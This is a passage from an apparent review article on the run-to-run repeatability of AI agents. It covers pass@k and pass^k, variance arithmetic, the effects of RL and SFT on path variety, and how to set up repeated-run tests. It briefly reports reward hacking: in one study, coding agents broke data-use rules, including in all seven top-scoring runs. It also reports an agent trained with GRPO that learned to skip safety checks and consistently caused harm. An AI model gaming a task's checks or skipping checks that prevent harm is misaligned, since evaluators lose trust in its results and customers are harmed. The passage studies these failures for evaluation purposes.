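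Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. In most experiments, they took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers difficult science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The agent experiment used 500 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software and unit tests check the result.

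Their clearest finding is that variation made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer and on coding tasks where agents took more actions. On the science questions, longer reasoning also went with more errors, so variation itself must have increased, not just its share.

Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same task, splitting them at the task's median length. The longer and shorter runs scored about equally well, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer ones. This rules out the explanation that long runs are erratic only because they occur on hard tasks. It doesn't show that length causes variation, since an agent that makes a mistake may need more steps to recover. In fact, when they raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced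 variance in proportion to the number of answers, but agents can't use this method for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

To compare easy and hard questions, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose because variance shrank more slowly than bias. As with the change of refund agent, the larger models' remaining errors were more erratic, but that doesn't mean their answers varied more.

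The trend on hard questions was noisy. It also appeared in the Gemma 3 models but not in Llama 3 on MMLU, and reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. These size comparisons used multiple-choice questions, so they don't directly show how agents behave. For each question, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each, so some of the variance comes from changing the prompt rather than from differences between identical runs.

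The paper's other evidence about capability bears less directly on repeated runs. In one experiment, small models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. But the models ran at temperature 0 from 4,096 different starting points, so the variance is between starting points, not between runs of the same task. In a survey, one group of participants ranked AI models, animals, people and institutions by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, but these rankings reflect people's impressions.

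### Variance amplification, recalculated

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) makes the strongest claim that capability and variation are linked. The study tested 10 open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest two hours or more. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, at temperature 0.7. One scaffold gave the agent a notepad. This produced 23,392 completed runs.

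With the basic scaffold, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Partial-credit scores fell by half in software engineering but hardly changed in document processing. The notepad didn't improve any model's results on the longer tasks.

Khanal and colleagues measured how task length affects variation by dividing the variance of success on tasks of 30 minutes or more by the variance on shorter ones. They call this ratio the variance amplification factor. It was 2.37 or higher for the four strongest models and 1.26 or lower for the other six. They concluded that a high ratio is a "capability signature", not the sign of instability they had expected. In their account, strong models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on long tasks, while weak models consistently fail.

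But p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p, gives almost the same ratios. The last column below applies this formula to each model's average success rates on the longer and shorter tasks and divides one result by the other. This calculation uses the published rates but isn't in the paper.

| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Reported ratio | Ratio from p(1 − p) |
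|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
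| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The calculation reproduces the gap between the four strongest models and the rest. Some individual figures differ, by as much as 30% for Mistral Nemo, but all ten fall within the 95% confidence intervals that Khanal and colleagues report. Three of the top four models have intervals that overlap with that of Qwen3 32B, so the gap is less clear than Khanal and colleagues say. They describe the top four intervals as lying entirely above those of the bottom six.

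The pattern therefore follows mostly from the formula for variance, p(1 − p), which is largest when the success rate p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. When a strong model drops from 94% to 83%, its success rate moves closer to 50%, so its variance rises. Llama 3.1 8B drops from 18% to 5%, further from 50%, so its variance falls. A model's two success rates are nearly enough to predict its ratio, so the ratio adds little information about how the model behaves.

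The ratio also doesn't isolate variation between runs. Khanal and colleagues define it using the variance of success across tasks, but later describe it as a measure of run-to-run variation. Suppose an agent always solves the same 94 of 100 short tasks and the same 83 of 100 long ones. Its ratio would be 2.5, among the highest in the table, even though repeating a task never changes the result.

Khanal and colleagues advise developers to choose models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high ratio. But a model that succeeded on 95% of both short and long tasks would have a ratio of 1, which would count against it under this advice even though it would beat every model in the study on long tasks.

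Khanal and colleagues also report that two of the strongest models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had the most "meltdowns", which occurred in 19% and 13% of their runs on the longest tasks. They suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes collapse into confusion. However, they detect meltdowns by how varied an agent's choice of tools becomes over five calls, and their threshold requires at least four different tools. An agent that searches, opens a page, reads a file and then writes one could meet that condition while working sensibly, whereas an agent stuck repeating the same search would not.

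The measure suggests that these two models mix their tools more within a run, which may be a sign of breadth, but it doesn't show whether they use a different mix on the next run. Strong performance on long tasks also doesn't require such variety, since Kimi K2.5 had a meltdown rate of only 4% and did about as well as DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks.

### When the most accurate model is the most repeatable

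In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) counted the paths that agents took. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one paragraph. The agents had tools to search for documents by title, retrieve a document and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all.

| Model | Correct answers | Distinct paths in ten runs |
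|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 |

The two most accurate models took the fewest paths. The pattern isn't perfect, since Llama took more paths than Gemini but was slightly more accurate, and four models are too few to establish a general rule. Still, Claude was the most repeatable, which suggests that greater capability doesn't always bring more varied paths. Mehta also ran the four models on 50 SWE-bench tasks, where the agents could use any command-line instruction. The order of consistency was the same, with Claude first and Llama last, so the result wasn't limited to a task with only three tools.

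Within each model, more varied paths also went with lower accuracy. When an agent took at most two different paths in ten runs, it was right on 82% to 87% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more. Mehta uses this difference to decide when to trust an agent's answer.

Hard questions may cause both variation and mistakes, so Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from how often the four models answered it correctly, then checked whether the link between them remained. It did for Gemini, with a correlation of −0.49 between variety and correctness, and more weakly for GPT-5 and Llama, at −0.16 each. It disappeared for Claude, which Mehta attributes to the small number of questions on which Claude varied. The difficulty estimate is imperfect because it includes the answers of the model being tested. Mehta acknowledges that difficulty probably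 explains much of the link.

Claude's repeatability did not always help. By Mehta's count, 61% of Claude's errors, compared with 25% of Llama's, were on questions where the agent took at most two paths and the majority answer was wrong. Some of these errors came from the marking. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were actually right, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real mistakes that the agent made repeatedly.

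This is almost the reverse of Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models can have more erratic errors. The two studies use different measures, since Mehta judges whether an error is consistent partly by the path that led to it. Difficulty may also explain some of the difference, because most of the HotpotQA questions were easy for these models, and Hägele and colleagues found that on easy questions the errors of larger models became less erratic.

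### Difficulty, paths and the limits of comparing models

How difficulty affects outcomes is clearest with the same models on two tasks. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p). Suppose three models have these success rates:

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task: success rate | 50% | 80% | 95% |
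| Easy task: chance that two runs disagree | 50% | 32% | 9.5% |
| Hard task: success rate | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Hard task: chance that two runs disagree | 9.5% | 32% | 50% |

The strong model succeeds most often on both tasks, but it is the most repeatable of the three on the easy task and the least repeatable on the hard one. When models at first always fail a task, their outcomes must become less consistent before the models can succeed reliably. Researchers who choose tasks of different difficulty can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how capability relates to repeatability, even if breadth has no effect.

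Real agents lie between the fixed agent and the chancy one, so the arithmetic only sets limits on how much they vary. These limits tighten as accuracy approaches either extreme. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also have to be consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Even the much newer Astra 6.2 was inconsistent on about a third of the tasks in CoworkerBench.

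These limits don't apply to paths, which can differ even when every run succeeds. The evidence on paths gives the hypothesis some support, but only for some tasks. On GAIA, the more accurate agents tended to be less regular in their order of actions, while on τ-bench and HotpotQA the strongest models tended to be more regular. This may be because a broad repertoire shows only when a task allows many approaches, but SWE-bench allows many and Mehta's ranking was the same there. The GAIA result may also be due to length, which the published figures don't separate from the number of routes an agent knows.

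None of the four studies isolates generalisation, the subject of the hypothesis. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B differ in size, training data, training method and the range of tasks they can handle, and any of these could change how consistently an agent behaves between runs. Benchmark accuracy is also a poor substitute for generalisation, because a model may do well on airline requests after training on thousands of similar ones. A better test would start from a single model, broaden or narrow what it can do, and measure both its success on unfamiliar tasks and its variation between runs. Experiments that compare a model before and after further training are closer to this test.

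## What further training does to variety and repeatability

If researchers test a model before and after further training, its size and original training data stay the same, so any change in the range of tasks it can do, or in how similar its runs are, comes from the extra training. If they train two copies on the same tasks by different methods, they can also separate the effect of the method from that of the tasks.

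Training changes the success rate, which by itself changes how often two runs disagree. It therefore helps to look at pass@1, the average chance that a single run succeeds, alongside pass@k for a large k, which shows how many tasks the model can solve given enough attempts.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on recorded examples of good work. For the refund agent, a record might show the agent opening the reservation, checking the insurance and issuing the refund. Training raises the probability the model gives to each token in the record. If the agent opens the reservation first in every record, the model becomes less likely to open the customer's profile first, although that would work just as well.

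Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the agent make its own attempts and rewards success. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, in which the agent attempts each task several times and a program scores every attempt. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

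RL can favour one of two routes even when it rewards them equally. Suppose an agent opens the reservation in 50% of runs and the profile in 25%, both of which lead to a correct refund, and guesses and fails in the other 25%. The average reward is 0.75. In the simplest form of this training, the update for each option is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.125 for the reservation, 0.0625 for the profile and −0.1875 for guessing. The reservation route gains twice as fast as the profile route only because the agent already uses it more, so training for success can make the agent's paths more alike even when they are equally good.

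### How the average can rise while some tasks are lost

Suppose an airline receives ten kinds of refund request equally often, six of them ordinary and four awkward, and trains its agent on all ten.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the six ordinary kinds | 40% | 90% |
| Success rate on the four awkward kinds | 5% | 0% |
| Success on a single run (pass@1) | 26% | 54% |
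| Success in all three runs (pass^3) | 4% | 44% |
| At least one success in 100 runs (pass@100) | 99.8% | 60% |

Most customers are much better off with the trained agent, since each gets one run. But the untrained agent solved an awkward request about once in 20 attempts, so anyone able to recognise a correct answer could have found one by retrying, which no longer works after training.

GRPO can cause such losses because the agent rarely learns from the awkward requests. If its success rate on a request is 5%, all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time, and the agent then learns nothing from that request. Meanwhile, training on the ordinary requests keeps changing the same model. *POPE* (2026) calls this competition between problems the model can already solve and new ones "ray interference".

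### Reasoning problems before and after RL

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by RL with their base models (the same models before RL) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

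In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on those problems, on other problems from the same collection, and on MATH500, a separate benchmark. Each table cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256.

| Training steps | Practised problems | New problems, same collection | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
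| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

The first 150 steps brought large gains everywhere, with almost no losses. The next 300 added 16.4 points to pass@1 on practised problems but only 3.2 on new ones, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. On new problems, these later steps therefore slightly help users who get a single answer but hurt those who can check hundreds.

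The lists of solved problems show the same narrowing. A base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME24 at least once. After RL it solved 19, all among those 23. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. When the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in another benchmark, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

RL also tends to reduce the entropy of a model's choices. In the extreme case, called entropy collapse, probability concentrates on a small set of tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces this mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the refund example, where the more common route gains fastest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews work in which Cui and colleagues report that a fixed entropy bonus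 isn't enough to prevent collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature delays collapse but doesn't stop it.

Lower entropy doesn't fully explain why a model can no longer solve some problems after further training. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. With many attempts, the trained model then did slightly better than before, but still worse than the base model.

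### Agents that search, code and recover from errors

The problems in that study called for a single answer, with no tools and no chance to react to an error. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with an agent that could search a small set of documents (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*). They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL and another by SFT, using the same 200 questions. Each copy attempted every test question 64 times, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The hardest 100 questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first.

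| | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved at least once in 64 runs | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Questions gained / lost compared with base | – | 5 / 1 | 3 / 7 |
| Average number of distinct search sequences in 64 runs | 40.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |

On a single run, the RL agent succeeded slightly less often than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%). It solved more questions and varied its searches more, but was less dependable, as the hypothesis about breadth and repeatability predicts.

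However, the differences are small. If RL had no effect and each question whose outcome changed was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that neither kind of training covered, the RL agent gained three and lost three. Counting distinct search sequences also exaggerates variety, because two searches with the same purpose count as different if their wording differs.

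The contrast between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL agent solved nine of the hardest questions that the SFT agent never solved, while the SFT agent solved only one that the RL agent never did. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. SFT made the agent's paths more consistent, cutting the number of search sequences by almost two-thirds, but the agent did worse than the base model on these questions.

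This may have more to do with the demonstrations than with SFT itself. Zhai and colleagues built their demonstrations from the dataset's notes on which facts supported each answer, so the agent probably had a narrow set of procedures to copy. Yue and colleagues studied a model trained on a stronger model's long solutions, a form of SFT called distillation. It outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also notes that distillation can outperform RL in relatively small models.

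In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL agents kept their lead over their base models as the number of attempts grew. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on coding, tool use, database queries and a grid game. The lead depended on the agents having enough turns. On coding tasks, RL raised the smaller model's pass@8 from 48.3% to 59.0% with ten turns, but lowered it from 34.0% to 29.2% with a quarter as many.

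To find out why, Zhu and colleagues placed both versions of the smaller model in identical situations. The RL agent chose the better next action in 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the RL agent completed 38.5% of coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. RL had mostly taught the agent to recover from mistakes, which can make outcomes more consistent even when paths differ. This is little help when a mistake can't be undone, such as a refund that an airline can't take back.

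Researchers also disagree about the effect of longer training. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the model could solve fewer problems after more training steps. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *ProRL*, in which prolonged RL increased the number of solvable problems. They also cite work that attributes such gains to new combinations of skills the base model already had.

### Does the training carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

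*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared SFT and RL on tasks whose rules or visual appearance changed after training. Models trained by RL coped with the changes, while models trained by SFT tended to apply the rules they had memorised. SFT was still useful as a first stage because it stabilised the format of the model's answers enough for RL to work. *CM2* (2026) also found an advantage for RL, this time in agents. After RL with simulated tools, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 8 to 12 points higher than its SFT counterpart on three tool-use benchmarks.

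RL's gains can transfer poorly to other environments, despite its advantage over SFT. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five environments, such as a web shop or a simulated household, and tested it in all five. On average, scores in the training environment rose by 51 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 41 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Scores in the other four rose by about 3 points for both models. Some agents got worse in environments they hadn't trained in. For example, training the larger model in BabyAI, a grid world, reduced its web shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Training in a mix of environments gave better overall results.

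Results also depend on what the agent learns from. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) tested trained agents on 92 tool-use tasks from a benchmark they hadn't been trained on. An agent trained on trajectories completed 13.0% of the tasks, no more than the base model. Adding training on how the scaffold works, including which obligations are still pending and when to stop, raised this to 21.7%.

These are average success rates, which don't show how often an agent succeeds on every run of an unfamiliar task. *CAST* (2026) uses a more informative test for trained agents, measuring pass^k on τ-bench and on τ-trait, which extends τ-bench with more varied customers and two more domains, telecoms and telehealth.

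### Training for success on every run

Developers could also train for repeatability directly. A task with success rate p has a pass@3 of 1 − (1 − p)³ and a pass^3 of p³. A small increase in p raises pass@3 by about 3(1 − p)² times that increase, and pass^3 by about 3p² times it. These multipliers determine which tasks an agent would concentrate on in training.

| Current success rate | Weight when training for pass@3 | Weight when training for pass^3 |
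|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 2.43 |

Training for pass@3 puts most weight on tasks the agent rarely solves and little on those it has nearly mastered. Training for pass^3 does the opposite, so it would make an agent dependable on familiar tasks but barely expand the range of tasks it can solve.

*RSPO* (2025), which trains for pass@k, shows how much the aims of variety and repeatability differ. If a model solves a task half the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is less than 1 in 1,000, so *RSPO* treats further improvement on that task as redundant. The chance that all ten succeed is equally small, which would be a serious problem for ten customers with the same request. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that training for pass@k can even lower pass@1, because putting so much weight on rarely solved tasks can change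 the model in ways that make it worse at the others.

In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for acting consistently. They compared pairs of runs turn by turn, scoring equivalent actions 0, contradictory ones 1 and unclear cases 0.5, then added up the scores, giving later turns less weight. A small network learned to predict this total from the conversation so far, and the agent earned more reward when the prediction was low. The reward didn't depend on whether the agent completed the task.

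They tested Qwen2.5 models on eight tasks from each of two benchmarks, with eight runs per task. They measured variation as the standard deviation of the agent's progress divided by the agent's average progress.

| | Average progress | Variation in progress | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, 3B model | 0.293 → 0.362 | 0.86 → 0.43 | 14.1% → 18.8% |
| ToolSandbox, 7B model | 0.557 → 0.562 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 29.7% → 25.0% |
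| τ²-bench, 3B model | 0.240 → 0.332 | 1.25 → 0.92 | 9.4% → 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, 7B model | 0.309 → 0.349 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 11.2% → 12.5% |

Variation fell in three of the four cases, but dividing by the average makes some of this misleading. For the 3B model on τ²-bench, the rise in average progress would have lowered the measure by about 28% even if the spread of results had stayed the same. The reported fall was 26%. The ToolSandbox results are better evidence of greater consistency. The fall in pass@1 for the 7B model there amounts to three fewer successes in 64 runs, too few to establish a cost. (The paper also reports pass^3, but several of its figures are higher than pass@1, which is impossible on the same tasks.)

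If the reward measures only consistency, an agent that always fails in the same way earns the maximum. On one task, the 7B model's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 while its results became more alike. Abichandani and colleagues think starting from a competent agent prevented this from happening more widely. They also warn that the method may require retraining for new domains.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained agents to avoid rare disasters. Their tasks had a hidden hazard that was present in roughly one run in ten, and the agent could discover it only by checking before it acted. Checking cost a little reward every time. They compared GRPO with their own method, TAP, which gives the worst attempts in each group exponentially more weight. On CAPE-Bench, one of their benchmarks, Qwen3-8B had these results:

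| | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when there was no hazard | 64.8% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Harm caused when there was a hazard | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |

GRPO made the agent more consistent in both situations, but when there was a hazard it was consistently wrong. Before training, it had sometimes checked first, and GRPO removed this useful variation because skipping the check earned more reward on average. After TAP, the agent habitually checked first. The other two models that Dong and colleagues tested improved less. OLMo-3-7B's harm rate fell only from 34.4% to 27.9%, and it completed fewer tasks after TAP than after GRPO.

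TAP reduces repeated harm, which is related to pass^k but different, because an agent can be harmless on every run and still fail the task. Dong and colleagues also tested whether TAP worsened performance on tasks unlike those in training. Instruction-following scores never fell by more than 0.6 points, and tool-use scores changed little for two of the three models. The third, Gemma-3-4B, became worse at recognising when no available tool applied, with accuracy falling from 50.8% to 37.5% on one test and from 57.0% to 42.4% on another.

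### A trade-off, or two gains at once?

Some training has improved both reliability and success on new problems, so the evidence doesn't support a general trade-off between them. Yue and colleagues' MATH500 results are an example, although they didn't report pass^3. Before training, pass@1 was 34.5%, so pass^3 was at most 34.5%, because an agent can't succeed in all three runs more often than in one. After 150 steps, pass@1 was 74.4%, so pass^3 was at least 0.744³, or about 41%. It would equal that minimum if every problem were equally hard, and any differences in difficulty make it higher. The model had not trained on MATH500, and its pass@256 didn't fall. However, the problems were similar to the mathematics problems it had practised, and some of the gain may come from learning to format its answers.

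Training for a long time on a narrow set of tasks, or copying a narrow set of paths, does create a conflict between variety and repeatability, but better methods can reduce it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that achieved a higher pass@1 than standard training for pass@1, and did better than a method designed for pass@k at every k tested. Zhu and colleagues kept GRPO but varied the number of turns the agent was allowed in training. On coding tasks, this raised the smaller model's pass@8 from 29.2% to 38.1% with a quarter of the turns, and from 59.0% to 61.2% with all of them.

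## Repeating the same task and counting successes

Running an agent once per task doesn't show whether it would get the same result every time. To measure how repeatable its refund agent is, an airline has to give it the same requests more than once. It might take 100 real requests, run the agent ten times on each, and count how many of the ten runs end correctly. Counting is easier than keeping everything else the same between runs and not concluding too much from a few runs.

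### Setting up the runs

The tester resets the environment to its starting state before each run. If the agent cancelled a booking in the first run, that booking must be restored before the second, and the agent must not keep any notes from the first. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 584 times on a single task. They gave each run its own container, an isolated copy of the files and software, so that nothing carried over.

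The model version, instructions, tools, temperature and limits on time and steps also have to stay the same. This is only partly possible with a hosted model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model's name and the agent's version, but the provider could change the underlying software or the load on its servers at any time, and the variation they measured includes the effects of any such changes. A tester comparing two agents can reduce this problem by alternating their runs, so that a change at the provider affects both.

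The test should use the same settings the airline will use with customers, even if others look more repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models with two scaffolds on 500 SWE-bench tasks, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at each model's recommended temperature. Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0. With one scaffold, temperature 0 also cut the success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. A test at that setting would have badly underrated an agent that normally runs at temperature 1.

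The tester should decide what counts as a success, including how to treat crashes, before seeing any results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, mentions frequent restarts because the testing infrastructure breaks. Restarting makes sense for a tester who wants to know what the model can do. But an airline testing an agent that handles refunds should count crashes too, perhaps in a separate column, because a customer whose request crashes doesn't get her refund.

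Successes need checking as well as failures. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, under written rules about which data they could use. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. METR has reviewers examine suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent scores well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

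Once the runs are in, the tester can sort the tasks into those the agent solved every time, some of the time and never. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in software products, gave 11 models three attempts at each task, with no partial credit. It reports each model's average success, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time. For Kimi-K3, which had the highest average at 73.8%, those figures are enough to work out the full breakdown:

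| Successes in three runs | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 58.8% |
| 2 | 16.1% |
| 1 | 12.7% |
| 0 | 12.4% |

GPT-5.5 solved 57.6% of the tasks every time, solved 25.4% some of the time and never solved the other 17.0%. Kimi-K3 solved 4.7 percentage points more of the tasks at least once but only 1.2 points more every time, so most of its lead came from tasks it solved only some of the time.

These categories depend on the number of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all five of five runs 59% of the time, but all ten of ten runs only 35% of the time. The "every time" group therefore tends to shrink as the tester adds runs, and a report that uses the label should give the number of runs.

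### From counts to pass@k and pass^k

Suppose the agent succeeds in c of its n runs on a task. Its estimated pass@1 on that task is c/n. The usual estimates of the other two figures are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The tester calculates each figure for every task and then averages over the tasks. In words, the pass^k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The pass@k estimate is the share of groups with at least one success.

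If the refund agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, there are 120 ways to pick three of the runs, and 56 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 56/120, or 0.47. A quicker method would be to cube the observed success rate, but this gives 0.8³ = 0.51, and the gap widens for larger k:

| k | pass^k from the formula | 0.8 to the power k | pass@k from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
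| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Cubing the observed success rate makes an agent look more repeatable than it is, because it amounts to picking three runs with replacement. The same run can be picked two or three times, and its result always matches itself. The formula uses only groups of three different runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all three runs in a group succeed with probability p³, so the estimate is right on average. The error from cubing can be large when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^3 of 0.125, but cubing its success rate over five runs gives 0.20 on average.

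The formula's estimate for a single task is still rough. With 8 successes out of 10, the true success rate could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. These errors mostly cancel when the tester averages over many tasks, so the figures describe an agent's performance on a whole set of requests much better than on a single request. Running each task more than k times also helps, because a task run exactly three times can contribute only 0 or 1 to pass^3, while ten runs allow values in between.

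### Why the average doesn't determine pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a customer-service benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and a run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on 61.2% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was under 25%.

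If every task had been equally hard, with a 61.2% chance of success each time, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. If GPT-4o had always solved the same tasks and always failed the others, pass^8 would have stayed at 61.2%. The observed figure lies between these limits, so the tasks must have differed in difficulty, and results on at least some of them must have varied from run to run. An agent that always solves 24% of the tasks and has a 49% chance on each of the rest would produce this figure, but many other mixtures would fit equally well. Telling them apart requires the success counts for each task.

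Later studies found the same gap between the two calculations. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. Each run was a single answer, without tools or feedback. The table shows two of those models alongside GPT-4o on τ-bench and two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on SWE-bench. The third column is a new calculation.

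| Model and test | pass@1 | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard | Reported pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail tasks (k = 8) | 61.2% | 2.0% | under 25% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench (k = 5) | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench (k = 5) | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, programming (k = 5) | 53.8% | 4.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, programming (k = 5) | 52.8% | 4.1% | 43.0% |

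The last two rows show why the difference matters when choosing a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the slightly higher average, but of the 100 problems, the number solved on every run was seven higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few problems, part of that gap may be luck.

In τ-bench, a repeated task is only roughly the same each time. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 but the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording changed from run to run. Their pass^8 therefore includes variation from the customer. This is realistic, but two studies that use different models as the customer may get different figures for the same agent.

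The tasks have also changed since 2024. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the successor benchmark τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with older ones.

*SEATauBench* also divides pass^3 by pass@1 and calls the result a robustness measure. This ratio is the chance that two more runs would both succeed on a task where the agent has just succeeded. It is 0.80 for Kimi-K3 on E-Bench. For the two agents at 60%, it is 1 for the fixed agent and 0.36 for the chancy one. An airline that has watched a demonstration go well can use the ratio to judge how likely the agent is to repeat that success. However, an agent that can handle only one request in a hundred, but handles that one every time, also scores 1.

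### Outcome consistency and two traps

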